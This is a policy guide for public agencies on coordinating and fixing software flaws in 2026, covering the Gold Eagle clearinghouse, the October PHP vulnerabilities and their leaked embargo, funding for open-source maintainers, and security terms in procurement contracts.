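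At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse's daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA said in a 14 August fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

### A report's path through the clearinghouse

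The technical core is VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, where reporters, vendors and coordinators can work on a case in private. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also operates CERT/CC, runs it. From the official descriptions, a report should travel roughly like this:

1. **Intake.** Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, Cybersecurity Dive reports.
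2. **Validation.** Software helps check whether the flaw is real.
3. **Removal of duplicates.** The system groups reports of the same flaw, so that a maintainer should receive one report and not twelve.
4. **Ranking.** Automated tools and AI set priorities, and engineers from industry and government decide what needs fixing first.
5. **Coordination.** CERT/CC receives the ranked reports and decides which ones to take to vendors for coordinated disclosure.
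6. **Disclosure.** CISA and CERT/CC publish through VINCE, which is CISA's main disclosure tool.

Officials have been inconsistent about how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE. In July, the White House presented VINCE as the place where reports enter the clearinghouse. In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as an addition to VINCE that helps receive and confirm reports and remove duplicates, according to Executive Gov. The difference hardly matters to someone reporting a flaw, because the report starts at VINCE either way.

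The benefits agency doesn't need Gold Eagle for its Docslot flaw, because it knows the vendor and CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure. Gold Eagle would be more useful if the scan had found 80 flaws in 30 open-source packages, because the agency's staff would struggle to contact 30 projects and work out which flaws somebody else had already reported.

Distributing the findings is harder than collecting them. When Gold Eagle launched, a senior White House official said its administrators were still building a way to tell affected organisations about flaws without leaking them. A hospital should therefore not assume that Gold Eagle will warn it about a flaw in its patient portal.

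### What Gold Eagle leaves to others

Gold Eagle can't order a vendor to fix anything. Companies join voluntarily, and a vendor that ignored the benefits agency can ignore the clearinghouse as well. CISA can publish a flaw after 45 days, which puts some pressure on the vendor, but it could do that before Gold Eagle existed. The EU, by contrast, legally requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws.

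Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle also doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes or incident reporting. If the agency finds that an intruder has read claimants' documents through Docslot, it must still report the break-in, even if it has already reported the flaw to VINCE.

It is hard to tell how much Gold Eagle has achieved. The number of flaws received, confirmed or fixed does not appear in the White House's launch statement, Wiley Rein's alert of 3 September, or GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, from late August. Since then, Congress has extended the law that protects companies when they share information, though only for a few months. CISA's vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, also planned to start a new job in November, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief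 departing agency after nearly six years* (2026).

### Is the clearinghouse worth having?

Several critics think the clearinghouse duplicates something the government already had. "There's no need for the government to step in here," Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive. He points out that Congress gave this job to CISA, and that the administration then cut CISA's staff and froze many of its partnerships with operators. He would rather restaff the agency. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* calls the clearinghouse "CISA with some extra bits". Industry had also started at least three coordination projects, named Akrites, Athena and Lightwell.

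CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts rather than replacing them. This addresses the fear of a government takeover, but not Stamos's point about staff.

The administration's best argument is that uncoordinated scanning wastes effort. Suppose three projects each have 100 hidden flaws, and a model finds any given flaw 40% of the time. If three teams all scan the same project, they find about 78 flaws, assuming the scans are independent. If each team scans a different project, they find about 120. Spreading the teams out is therefore better at first, but about 60 flaws remain in each project, so someone should eventually scan it again.

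Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on disclosure for many years, doubts that Gold Eagle can spread the teams out. It can coordinate only the people who join, and researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like. She thinks a more realistic aim is to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans, which they could do with a shared list.

Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, thinks the clearinghouse's validation work is also less useful than it sounds, because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He may be right about companies with good security teams, but curl's maintainers were still rejecting three reports in four and would probably welcome the help.

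Capacity looks like the more serious problem. Moussouris says CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and automation may not be enough to make up for that. In a hypothetical case where 600 reports arrive each week, 40% are duplicates and half of the rest are false, software could cut the number to 180. If the analysts can coordinate 100 cases a week, their backlog still grows by 80 a week. After half a year it reaches 2,080, and a new case waits almost five months, longer than the usual 90-day embargo.

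The order offers little financial help. The White House describes Gold Eagle as using the government's existing authorities and resources, and the order's one provision on grants covers tools for detecting flaws. It doesn't mention grants for repairs, even though repairs have the longest queues. Instead, the administration says government and industry engineers will help fix flaws. That could make a difference to a volunteer project, but it depends on how many engineers take part, and the launch statement doesn't give a number.

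A large store of unfixed flaws would also attract spies and criminals. Moussouris calls it "a juicy target for adversaries", who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects and companies. The concern is sound, and the White House official's remarks about leaks suggest that the administration shares it. People who report flaws can reduce the damage from a break-in by describing the flaw in the first submission and sending the working exploit only if an analyst asks for it.

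Trust matters because companies can decline to join. Moussouris argues that researchers and vendors have built decades of trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, while Treasury has no such relationships and no experience doing this work. The Record reports that the administration also forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. Anthropic has nevertheless said it will take part in Gold Eagle.

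Even the sceptics think government could do well at telling operators which patch to install first, or how to protect a machine that can't take the patch, because officials know which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting. Bob Costello, a former CISA chief information officer, expects small operators and local governments to gain the most. They can't easily buy that knowledge, so a small utility has more reason to hope Gold Eagle succeeds than a large bank with its own analysts does.

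Moussouris wants the programme to record a baseline now so that people can later judge whether it helped. The most useful measures would be the number of days from a report to the vendor's acknowledgement, from acknowledgement to a patch, and from the patch to its installation at a sample of operators. A count of reports received would mostly measure how much scanning was done.

### The 2015 law that protects sharing

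A company that tells the government about an unpatched flaw risks lawsuits from customers and investigations by regulators, and a joint effort with competitors might break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lowers these risks. Wiley Rein lists protection from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, monitoring networks and deploying defensive measures, which can include fixes. The Act also provides antitrust protection, confidentiality and protection from regulatory enforcement.

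The liability protection covers sharing information about a flaw, but not the flaw itself. If Docslot's vendor reports the flaw to Gold Eagle, a customer should find it hard to sue over the report, but a hospital that lost patient records because of the flaw might still sue over the loss.

A stopgap spending bill moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The administration has also asked for a ten-year extension.

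Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that any long renewal of the Act include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 8 December, House lawmakers released another stopgap that would extend the Act to 19 March 2027. The Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). Paul is about to give up the chair, which may make a longer renewal easier.

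A senior White House official said of a lapse, "Without that reauthorization, this effort is fundamentally challenged." That is plausible for Gold Eagle, which needs many companies to share a lot of information quickly. A lapse would threaten ordinary disclosure less, because CERT/CC had coordinated it for 27 years before Congress passed the Act, and a customer who reports a flaw privately to the vendor isn't sharing it with the government.

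Some companies want more than the Act offers. Shane Barney, a former federal CISO who now works for Keeper Security, says there is little detail about how the government would protect a company that voluntarily reports a flaw it hasn't fixed. Wiley Rein suggests that contract terms for joining Gold Eagle could provide some protection if the Act lapses or doesn't fully apply. A utility that wants to take part should get those terms in writing before sharing anything, and ask its lawyers what happens to information it shared before a lapse.

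### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

Intelligence agencies also want to know about unpatched flaws, which they can use to break into other countries' systems. They start to lose that access once a vendor patches the flaw. But American hospitals may use the same product, so keeping the flaw secret leaves them exposed. The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

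CISA takes part in that review but says that reports it collects under its disclosure programme are exempt, citing section 5.4 of the review's charter. So the other agencies don't vote on whether to withhold a flaw that a hospital reports to CISA. The exemption depends on how CISA obtained the report, not on how the flaw was found, so it should cover AI-found flaws. It should also cover flaws that CISA finds with its own model, because CISA counts its own analysis as one of the ways it collects reports.

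The exemption doesn't cover flaws that the NSA or the military finds for itself, with or without AI, because the review exists for that kind of flaw.

Some flaws that Gold Eagle handles may not be exempt from the review. A report that enters through VINCE and becomes an ordinary CISA case should be exempt. But CISA wrote its policy before the clearinghouse existed, and the executive order tells the clearinghouse to discover flaws as well as receive them. If a Treasury or Department of War engineer working in Gold Eagle finds a flaw with a frontier model, it isn't clear that CISA has "collected" it. The order doesn't mention the review, so the administration needs to answer this question in writing.

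Exempting a flaw from the review stops the agencies from voting to withhold it, but doesn't by itself stop an intelligence agency that sees the report from using the flaw during the embargo, before a patch is released. The NSA helped shape the clearinghouse, so a cautious vendor might ask who can open its case in VINCE and what they may do with the contents.

AI weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret, because it makes others more likely to find them. If other people have a 1% chance of finding a flaw each month, it has an 89% chance of staying secret for a year. If their chance rises to 10% a month, the chance of it staying secret for a year falls to 28%. These rates are illustrative, but the 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest that separate searches now often find the same flaws. A friendly finder would get the flaw patched, which would end its value to the intelligence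 agency, while a hostile one could use it to attack the hospitals.

Early access to new AI models under Executive Order 14409 could briefly strengthen the case for keeping flaws secret. During the government's head start of up to 30 days with a new model, the NSA might find flaws that nobody else can. Many of those flaws won't stay secret for long once the developer's other partners start searching with the same model, so agencies reviewing them should give little weight to the prospect of using them to gather intelligence for years.

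The simplest course for the benefits agency is to send the Docslot report to the vendor first and then to CISA. Once the vendor has the details, it can write a patch regardless of what the intelligence agencies would have preferred. The copy sent to CISA falls under the exemption.

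## Working with open-source maintainers

If Docslot's vendor ignores a report, the benefits agency can complain to it as a paying customer, but much of the software Docslot relies on has no such company behind it. For example, Docslot might be written in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. PHP is open source, so anyone can use, read and change it for free, but the people who maintain it owe the agency nothing. If someone finds a flaw in PHP, Docslot's vendor has to wait for those maintainers to fix it, like everyone else. In October 2026, two such flaws led governments across Europe to take their websites offline.

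### A few maintainers and no contract

PHP, a programming language from the 1990s, runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, including Wikipedia, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). No company owns it, but a nonprofit, the PHP Foundation, pays some of the developers. The foundation's executive director, Elizabeth Barron, is its only full-time staff member and works with 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The board members are unpaid, and the foundation's money comes from donations and grants.

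The PHP project publishes source code, which Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others turn into packages that administrators can install. Moren (2026), in *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer, of course*, describes how much of this work falls to one person. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) identifies him as Ondřej Surý.

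An agency can buy some protection through paid support from a company such as Red Hat, which gives it someone to call and a contract to cite. But a support contract doesn't increase the number of developers who understand the code deep inside PHP, and repairs there still depend on those few people.

### How reports use up maintainers' time

Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports because they described no vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or couldn't be reproduced. Some of the 106 still led to improvements in the code. Daubois, who works on the team, gives these figures in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026).

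The team therefore closed about seven reports a week, and seven for every flaw it published. Daubois says that ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. If each check took four hours (a hypothetical figure), the closed reports alone would have taken 28 hours a week, which is most of one person's job on a partly volunteer team.

Sound contributions also take maintainers' time. Barron told Reuters that PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, while the number of contributors had not doubled. The security team uses AI to group reports with the same cause and to test whether a claimed attack works, but a person decides every case, and there is still a backlog.

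A good report to PHP is much like one to a vendor. Daubois says reporters most often neglect to explain the impact, though it decides the severity. The agency should also read the project's policy on what counts as a vulnerability. If a benefits website passes a visitor's text to a database without checking it, PHP's team will treat that as the website's mistake, and the agency will have to fix its own code.

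Daubois also says that while PHP assigns its own CVE identifiers, many smaller projects get theirs through the code-hosting site GitHub, where some reviews now take weeks. A scanner that searches by CVE identifier could miss a flaw in one of those projects even after the maintainers have fixed it.

### 2024: an audit and a stalled fix

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source software with public money, commissioned an audit of PHP in 2024. The security firm Quarkslab spent two months on the audit. The budget limited it to the most critical parts of the code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Quarkslab found 27 vulnerabilities, as heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports.

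A PHP developer repairing one of them noticed signs of another problem, now known as CVE-2026-109618. PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request can use. If a request reached the limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team suspected an attacker might use this to run a program on the server, but nobody could find a way to do it, and other flaws had clearer effects.

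The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes what happened next. The team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't choose one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

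Few officials could have known about this problem in 2024, but a public funder was better placed than most. It could have paid for repairs as well as the audit, and asked after six months which problems were still open. More money would have paid for developers' time but might not have settled the argument, so a funder should also ask how a project decides when its experts disagree. PHP's security team is now moving towards majority decisions.

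Any agency could have spent those two years finding out which of its systems ran PHP, without knowing about a particular flaw.

### August 2026: a working attack

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes how a working attack on PHP was found through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cyber models. Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported the attack, which had the same cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but its statement doesn't credit that scan with finding the attack.

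The patch would also have to fix a related flaw, CVE-2026-109619, in which a fatal error at the wrong point could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz as saying that at least one of the two flaws affected every PHP version from the past decade.

The repair had stalled for months, but this time it took 71 days. Volker Dusch, a security engineer working with the Foundation, explained to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that the same mistake could occur in many places and that missing one would mean another release. The developers who wrote the patch could drop everything else because the Foundation paid them full time. The team also helped arrange fixes for versions PHP no longer supports, and briefed companies that run web filters so they could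 block attacks from the first day.

Money clearly helped, but the comparison with 2024 doesn't show how much, because in August the team also had a working attack to consider. That gave it a strong reason to stop arguing about drawbacks.

Nearly 100 vendors were preparing under the embargo. A national cyber agency could reasonably ask to join such a group, so that it knows the release date and has an alert drafted by then. Adding every department would be a mistake, because each new member makes a leak more likely.

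Even a vague warning can now give a flaw away. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told the security company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, according to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). A message telling 500 IT managers to expect a PHP update next week would have revealed at least as much.

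### 16 to 21 October: the secret gets out

PHP planned to release the patches on 22 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how that plan failed. Amazon's sighting, listed in the table, comes from InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Krebs reports when Cloudflare acted, and EconoTimes gives the release time, citing a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency.

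| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Chainguard finds the flaw independently |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers circulate online, with a wrong release time and a wrong severity score |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its working attack by mistake and deletes it, but copies spread |
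| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare turns on filter rules to protect its customers' websites |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software with the fix included |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the patches, a day early |

Whoever made the attempt Amazon saw must have either known about the secret flaw or found it independently. Chainguard's experience makes independent discovery quite believable.

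After the first leak, PHP brought the release forward by a day. It did not release the fix that afternoon because distributors were still packaging it. An immediate release would have shown attackers the fix while many users had no easy way to install it. PHP did publish a notice on 20 October telling users to "prepare now" (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*).

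Lorenc defends Chainguard's early release. He says that several vendors had confirmed attacks by Tuesday night, that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case, and that anyone could download the fixed software, not just Chainguard's customers. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replies that vendors had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaws, and that Chainguard acted without talking to the PHP team. Lorenc says he told the group immediately.

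Lorenc's best argument is that Chainguard found the flaw easily, which suggests that the embargo was protecting less than its members thought. But his decision gave Chainguard's users a lead of about six hours, during which attackers could study the fix while everyone else waited for one.

### Taking websites offline

On the morning of 21 October, most website operators knew of a critical flaw but had no patch for it. EU officials advised organisations that couldn't apply the fixes to take affected sites offline, according to KSL's *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*. The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took sites down, according to Reuters' *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026). Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reports that Finland suspended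 public online government services and Oxford City Council closed its website as a precaution.

According to InfoQ, many operators lost much of that day to basic questions, such as whether any of their systems used PHP and how to confirm that an update had worked. An up-to-date inventory would have answered the first question in minutes. It should include PHP inside purchased products, which the vendor's component list ought to show.

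An agency can write its shutdown order in advance. The order should specify who can issue it overnight, which services close first, and what the public can use instead. A page of opening hours can be offline for a day without much harm, but a benefits site on the last day of enrolment needs a phone line, an extended deadline, or a filter that lets it stay online. The agency could also keep a plain copy of its most important pages that runs without PHP.

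If closing the benefits site for a day costs $20,000 and a breach would cost $2 million (both figures are invented), closing is worthwhile when the chance of a breach that day is above 1%. Nobody could estimate that chance well on 21 October. It was probably much lower for a site already behind a service such as Cloudflare's, which had filter rules in place more than ten hours before the patch.

### Attempts, retractions and the federal deadline

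Reports of attacks were confusing for almost a week. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before PHP released the patches. But *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA had observed no exploitation as of 21 October. Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. Greig reports that Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claim. Dusch told Barnes that several exploits shown on social media worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

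By Sunday, 25 October, several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the first convincing evidence of a successful attack came from honeypots run by the AI company Perplexity, where an intruder ran code. A successful attack on a honeypot shows that the method works, but not that any real organisation has suffered such an attack.

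CISA added both PHP flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 26 October and gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to address them. It wouldn't say what kind of exploitation it had seen, and under its rules attempted exploitation is enough for a listing. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear on 27 October, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

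An agency that waited for the catalog listing lost five days. If CISA's three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws outside the catalog had already applied, and these two flaws had qualified, agencies would have had to patch exposed systems by 24 October, a day before outside experts had working attacks.

Many websites remained exposed. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the scanning company Censys had counted 42 million internet-facing PHP services, and that a little over 10 million had the patch by 27 October. The official patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig also cites a VirusTotal count of at least 758,000 internet addresses with unsupported versions, and an estimate from Cisco's Talos researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. An agency with an older version needs either a supplier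 who will adapt the fix or a plan to upgrade.

The October patches were also incomplete. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which resulted from a gap in the earlier repair. Dusch had warned of this danger. The repeated updates also had drawbacks, and the NSA's network outage that month followed maintenance affecting PHP.

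### What public bodies can offer a project

**Paying for maintenance** has the most evidence behind it, although nearly all of that evidence comes from the organisations that receive the money. The Sovereign Tech Agency's audit led a developer to the worst PHP flaw two years before the emergency, but paying for an audit didn't get that flaw fixed. Later money paid for people instead of an audit. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security initiative, out of funding that the Linux Foundation had announced in March. The PHP Foundation used the grant to set up an Ecosystem Security Team under Dusch. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that his first tasks were to ask PHP developers what they needed most, recruit volunteers and scan other PHP projects.

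So Dusch was already in place when Calif asked for an urgent meeting in August. But Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* reports that the grant paid for only a six-month post. A six-month post that began in May would end in November, when PHP had to fix seven more critical flaws. Public funders who want projects ready for emergencies should pay for such posts for years at a time.

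**Staff lent by an agency** could reproduce incoming reports, test packages on different systems, or write installation instructions. A programmer on loan for three months won't learn PHP's memory management well enough to repair it, but there is plenty of this easier work. If a skilled tester checked half of PHP's weekly reports before the core team saw them, the team would save 14 hours a week, assuming an invented figure of four hours per closed report. The project has to trust the person, though, because incoming reports describe unfixed flaws.

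**Sending a tested patch with a report** works best for small mistakes, such as a missing check on text length. It would have helped less with the 2024 problem, because PHP's team already had several possible repairs and couldn't tell which would do the least damage. For a flaw like that, a large user can help more by running the proposed repair on a copy of its own systems and reporting what breaks. Chainguard helped test the October fixes this way before the dispute over their release. A government with hundreds of PHP websites could do the same on a much larger scale.

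**Agreeing on one contact route** takes little effort. If six teams in a department each scan PHP, the department should combine their findings and send them through the project's private form under one name. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same underlying problem within two weeks, and each report needed a careful reading. Gold Eagle is meant to remove such duplicates across organisations, but a department can start with its own. Daubois asks people not to open a public issue when a reply is slow, because that discloses the flaw before there is a fix.

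**Contributing fixes back** also saves the agency work. Suppose a contractor adapts the October patch for an old PHP version that a benefits site still needs. If the agency doesn't share the change, it must pay someone to reapply it to every later update, and the next agency that needs it will pay for the same work. The contract should let the agency share such changes. If a change repairs a flaw that isn't public yet, the agency should send it to the maintainers privately before publishing it.

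### Who should pay

Barron calls PHP "incredibly underfunded", given how heavily companies and governments rely on it. Dusch wants companies that earn a lot from PHP to give back "just a tiny fraction". Hamerel (2026), writing for a French cooperative that builds on PHP, argues in *Who Keeps the Web Running?* that the volunteer model will last only if somebody funds it. They are right that large users benefit, but those users have had decades to contribute and mostly haven't.

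Suppose that a PHP emergency costs each of 5,000 public bodies $3,000, and that $1 million a year of extra maintenance would prevent one such emergency every five years. Over five years, the bodies would together spend $5 million to save $15 million. But a single city would save only $600 a year on average, so it would never pay the $1 million itself, and it would get the same benefit if others paid. If all 5,000 split the cost equally, each would pay $200 a year.

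National governments can avoid this problem because they are responsible for thousands of users at once and can raise the money through taxes. This is the best argument for bodies like the Sovereign Tech Agency. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 mentions grants for tools that find flaws but none for repairs, which is nearly the opposite of what PHP needed in 2024. Government money also has risks, since a new administration can cancel it and a small project may come to depend on it.

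AI companies have so far given PHP mostly access and attention. OpenAI opened its most restricted cyber tool to the security team, and the Foundation's contacts at Alpha-Omega helped it get access to Mythos. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is fair for the working attack, but a human developer saw the first signs in 2024. The same technology has made reports much easier to write, so there is a good case for asking AI companies to pay for checking and repair in proportion to the flaws they report. This would not cover everything, because many reports come from strangers with AI subscriptions.

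Charging finders a fee would probably backfire. An independent researcher who has to pay to report a flaw may publish it or sell it instead. Maintainers can reasonably require finders to reproduce the flaw and explain its impact. Checking a report might take four hours no matter who does it, but finders who have to do the checking themselves will stop sending guesses.

A sensible first step for an agency planning its own budget is to list the ten or so open-source projects whose failure would shut down its most important services. It can then ask the maintainers of each project what they need. Some will want money, and others may prefer a tester or a faster server.

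### Deadlines that other people set

Maintainers object to schedules they never agreed to. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises them to answer a report quickly but promise only what they can do, because it is better to promise a fix in "two weeks" and deliver it than to promise one "tomorrow" and miss the date. It leaves the timetable for the maintainer and the reporter to agree on. A volunteer with a day job may get five reports in a week, each with its own 90-day deadline. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down.

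Without a deadline, work on a fix can drift, as PHP's did from 2024, though it isn't clear that a deadline would have sped up that fix. The PHP Foundation says the August reports changed its priorities by making the full impact clear, so a reporter who demonstrates the harm may achieve more than one who only sets a deadline. If a project can't fix the flaw in time, the reporter can extend the deadline in return for a workaround that users can apply immediately.

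Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, wants maintainers, researchers, providers and governments to write a "new shared playbook" for such cases. The dispute over Chainguard suggests that it should include rules on what evidence of an attack ends an embargo and who decides, because vendors who received the PHP patch early evidently disagreed about both.

CISA's deadlines apply to agencies, not volunteer maintainers, and an agency can often meet one without waiting for a patch. On 23 October, PHP warned of another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, in its feature for tracking upload progress. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that PHP advised users to switch the feature off until the next regular release, and that the patch came only in November. PHP had recommended the same change two days earlier, among other protections. Agencies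 that had already made it had nothing more to do, and the maintainers could finish the repair at their own pace.

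## Putting security duties into procurement

Unlike a volunteer who maintains PHP, a company that sells software owes its customers whatever the contract requires. The two sides usually agree on those terms years before anyone finds the flaw. Suppose the federal benefits agency hired a contractor in 2023 to run its public website, under a contract that allows ten working days to install a security patch. In December 2026, someone finds a flaw in Docslot that lets strangers take over the site, and CISA's directive gives the agency three calendar days to fix it. Ten working days are two weeks, so the contractor can miss CISA's deadline by 11 days without breaching the contract.

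### Eight terms and how to check them

The wording below is a starting point for a buyer's lawyers, and the numbers are examples. All days are calendar days.

| Term | Sample wording | How the buyer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | "The supplier will release a fix within 3 days of learning of a flaw that lets strangers take full control over the internet, within 14 days for other flaws that strangers can reach, and within 60 days for the rest." | Compare the dates of last year's flaw reports with the dates of the fixes |
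| Notice of exploited flaws | "The supplier will tell our security contact within 24 hours of learning that anyone has exploited, or tried to exploit, a flaw in the product, even if no fix exists." | Send the supplier's security address a test message and time the reply |
| Length of support | "The supplier will provide security updates at no extra charge until 31 December 2033." | Look for the same date on the supplier's public support page |
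| Right to test | "We may test our own copy of the product, including with AI models, and report flaws to the supplier and to CISA." | Read the licence for a clause that forbids testing, then run a small test in the first 90 days |
| Component list | "With every release, the supplier will send a machine-readable list of all components and their versions, including components inside other components." | Scan the delivered software with a separate tool and compare the two lists |
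| Tested rollback | "We will be able to return to the previous version within two hours without losing data." | Time a rollback on the test copy before accepting the product, and again each year |
| Subcontractors | "The supplier will place the same duties on every company that hosts, runs or writes part of the service, and will answer to us for their work." | Ask for the list of subcontractors and the matching clause from two of their contracts |
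| Exit | "If the supplier misses two deadlines in a year or ends support, we may leave without penalty and receive our data in an open format within 30 days." | Export the data once a year and try to load it elsewhere |

Deadlines add up along a supply chain. The hospital gets Docslot through a portal company, and a hosting company runs the portal. If the vendor, the portal company and the host each take the full three days they are allowed, the hospital gets its fix on day nine. The hospital's contract should therefore set one deadline that covers both the portal company and its host, counted from the day Docslot's vendor publishes the patch.

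A very short deadline can also lead a supplier to release a bad patch. The contract can let the supplier meet the three-day limit with a workaround that ends the exposure, such as turning off uploads, as long as a tested fix follows within a month.

Small penalties rarely change what a supplier does. If a customer pays $10,000 a month and a missed deadline earns a 5% credit, the supplier loses $500, while an emergency repair might cost it $40,000 in engineers' time. Losing the customer would cost $120,000 a year, so an exit clause gives the supplier a much stronger reason to act. But the clause only works if the supplier believes the customer could leave, and a customer that has never tried to export its data probably can't leave quickly.

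Checking that suppliers meet a contract term can take very little work. FedRAMP tests whether each cloud provider it certifies reads its security email. It introduced this rule after messages about a 2025 emergency directive failed to reach providers with neglected inboxes. FedRAMP (2026) reports that 652 services, or 99%, answered the test in July 2026. The other ten didn't respond after four reminders and an appeal to their government customers. FedRAMP published their names and gave them until 4 August to send a plan to fix the problem or lose their certification. The most common mistake was an inbox that rejected outside mail. A hospital could run the same test on its suppliers in an afternoon.

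### From an advisory to a list of affected systems

A component list, or SBOM, saves the most time on the day a new advisory appears. Suppose Docslot's vendor announces that every version before 4.10.2 has a critical flaw. The benefits agency has loaded its suppliers' lists into one database and linked each list to the system that runs the software. A member of staff types:

```
SELECT system, owner, version, exposed, list_date
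FROM components
WHERE name = 'docslot'
  AND version_before(version, '4.10.2')
ORDER BY exposed DESC;
```

In plain English, the query asks for every system that contains Docslot in a version older than 4.10.2, with internet-facing systems at the top. The answer takes seconds:

| System | Owner | Version | Exposed | Date of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits website | Benefits programme | 4.9.0 | Yes | 1 December 2026 |
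| Grants portal | Grants office | 4.8.1 | Yes | 4 October 2025 |
| Appeals archive | Legal department | 3.2.0 | No | 12 November 2026 |

The agency bought the grants portal as a finished product, and nobody in the grants office has heard of Docslot. Without the list, staff would probably have missed it. Each row also includes an owner to phone, which the agency has to record itself because that information can't come from the supplier's list.

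Small errors in such a query can make it miss a system. The function `version_before` compares version numbers piece by piece. A plain text comparison would place 4.9.0 after 4.10.2, because the character 9 comes after the character 1, and would leave out both the benefits website and the grants portal. The query can also miss a system if one supplier writes "docslot" and another writes "Docslot Upload Server". Suppliers can avoid this mismatch by using a standard package identifier in a common format such as CycloneDX or SPDX.

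The grants portal's list is 14 months old. The portal's supplier may have updated Docslot since then, or added it to other products whose old lists don't mention it. If a supplier releases monthly but sends a list only once a year, its customers' list is six months old on average. The sample clause therefore requires a list with every release.

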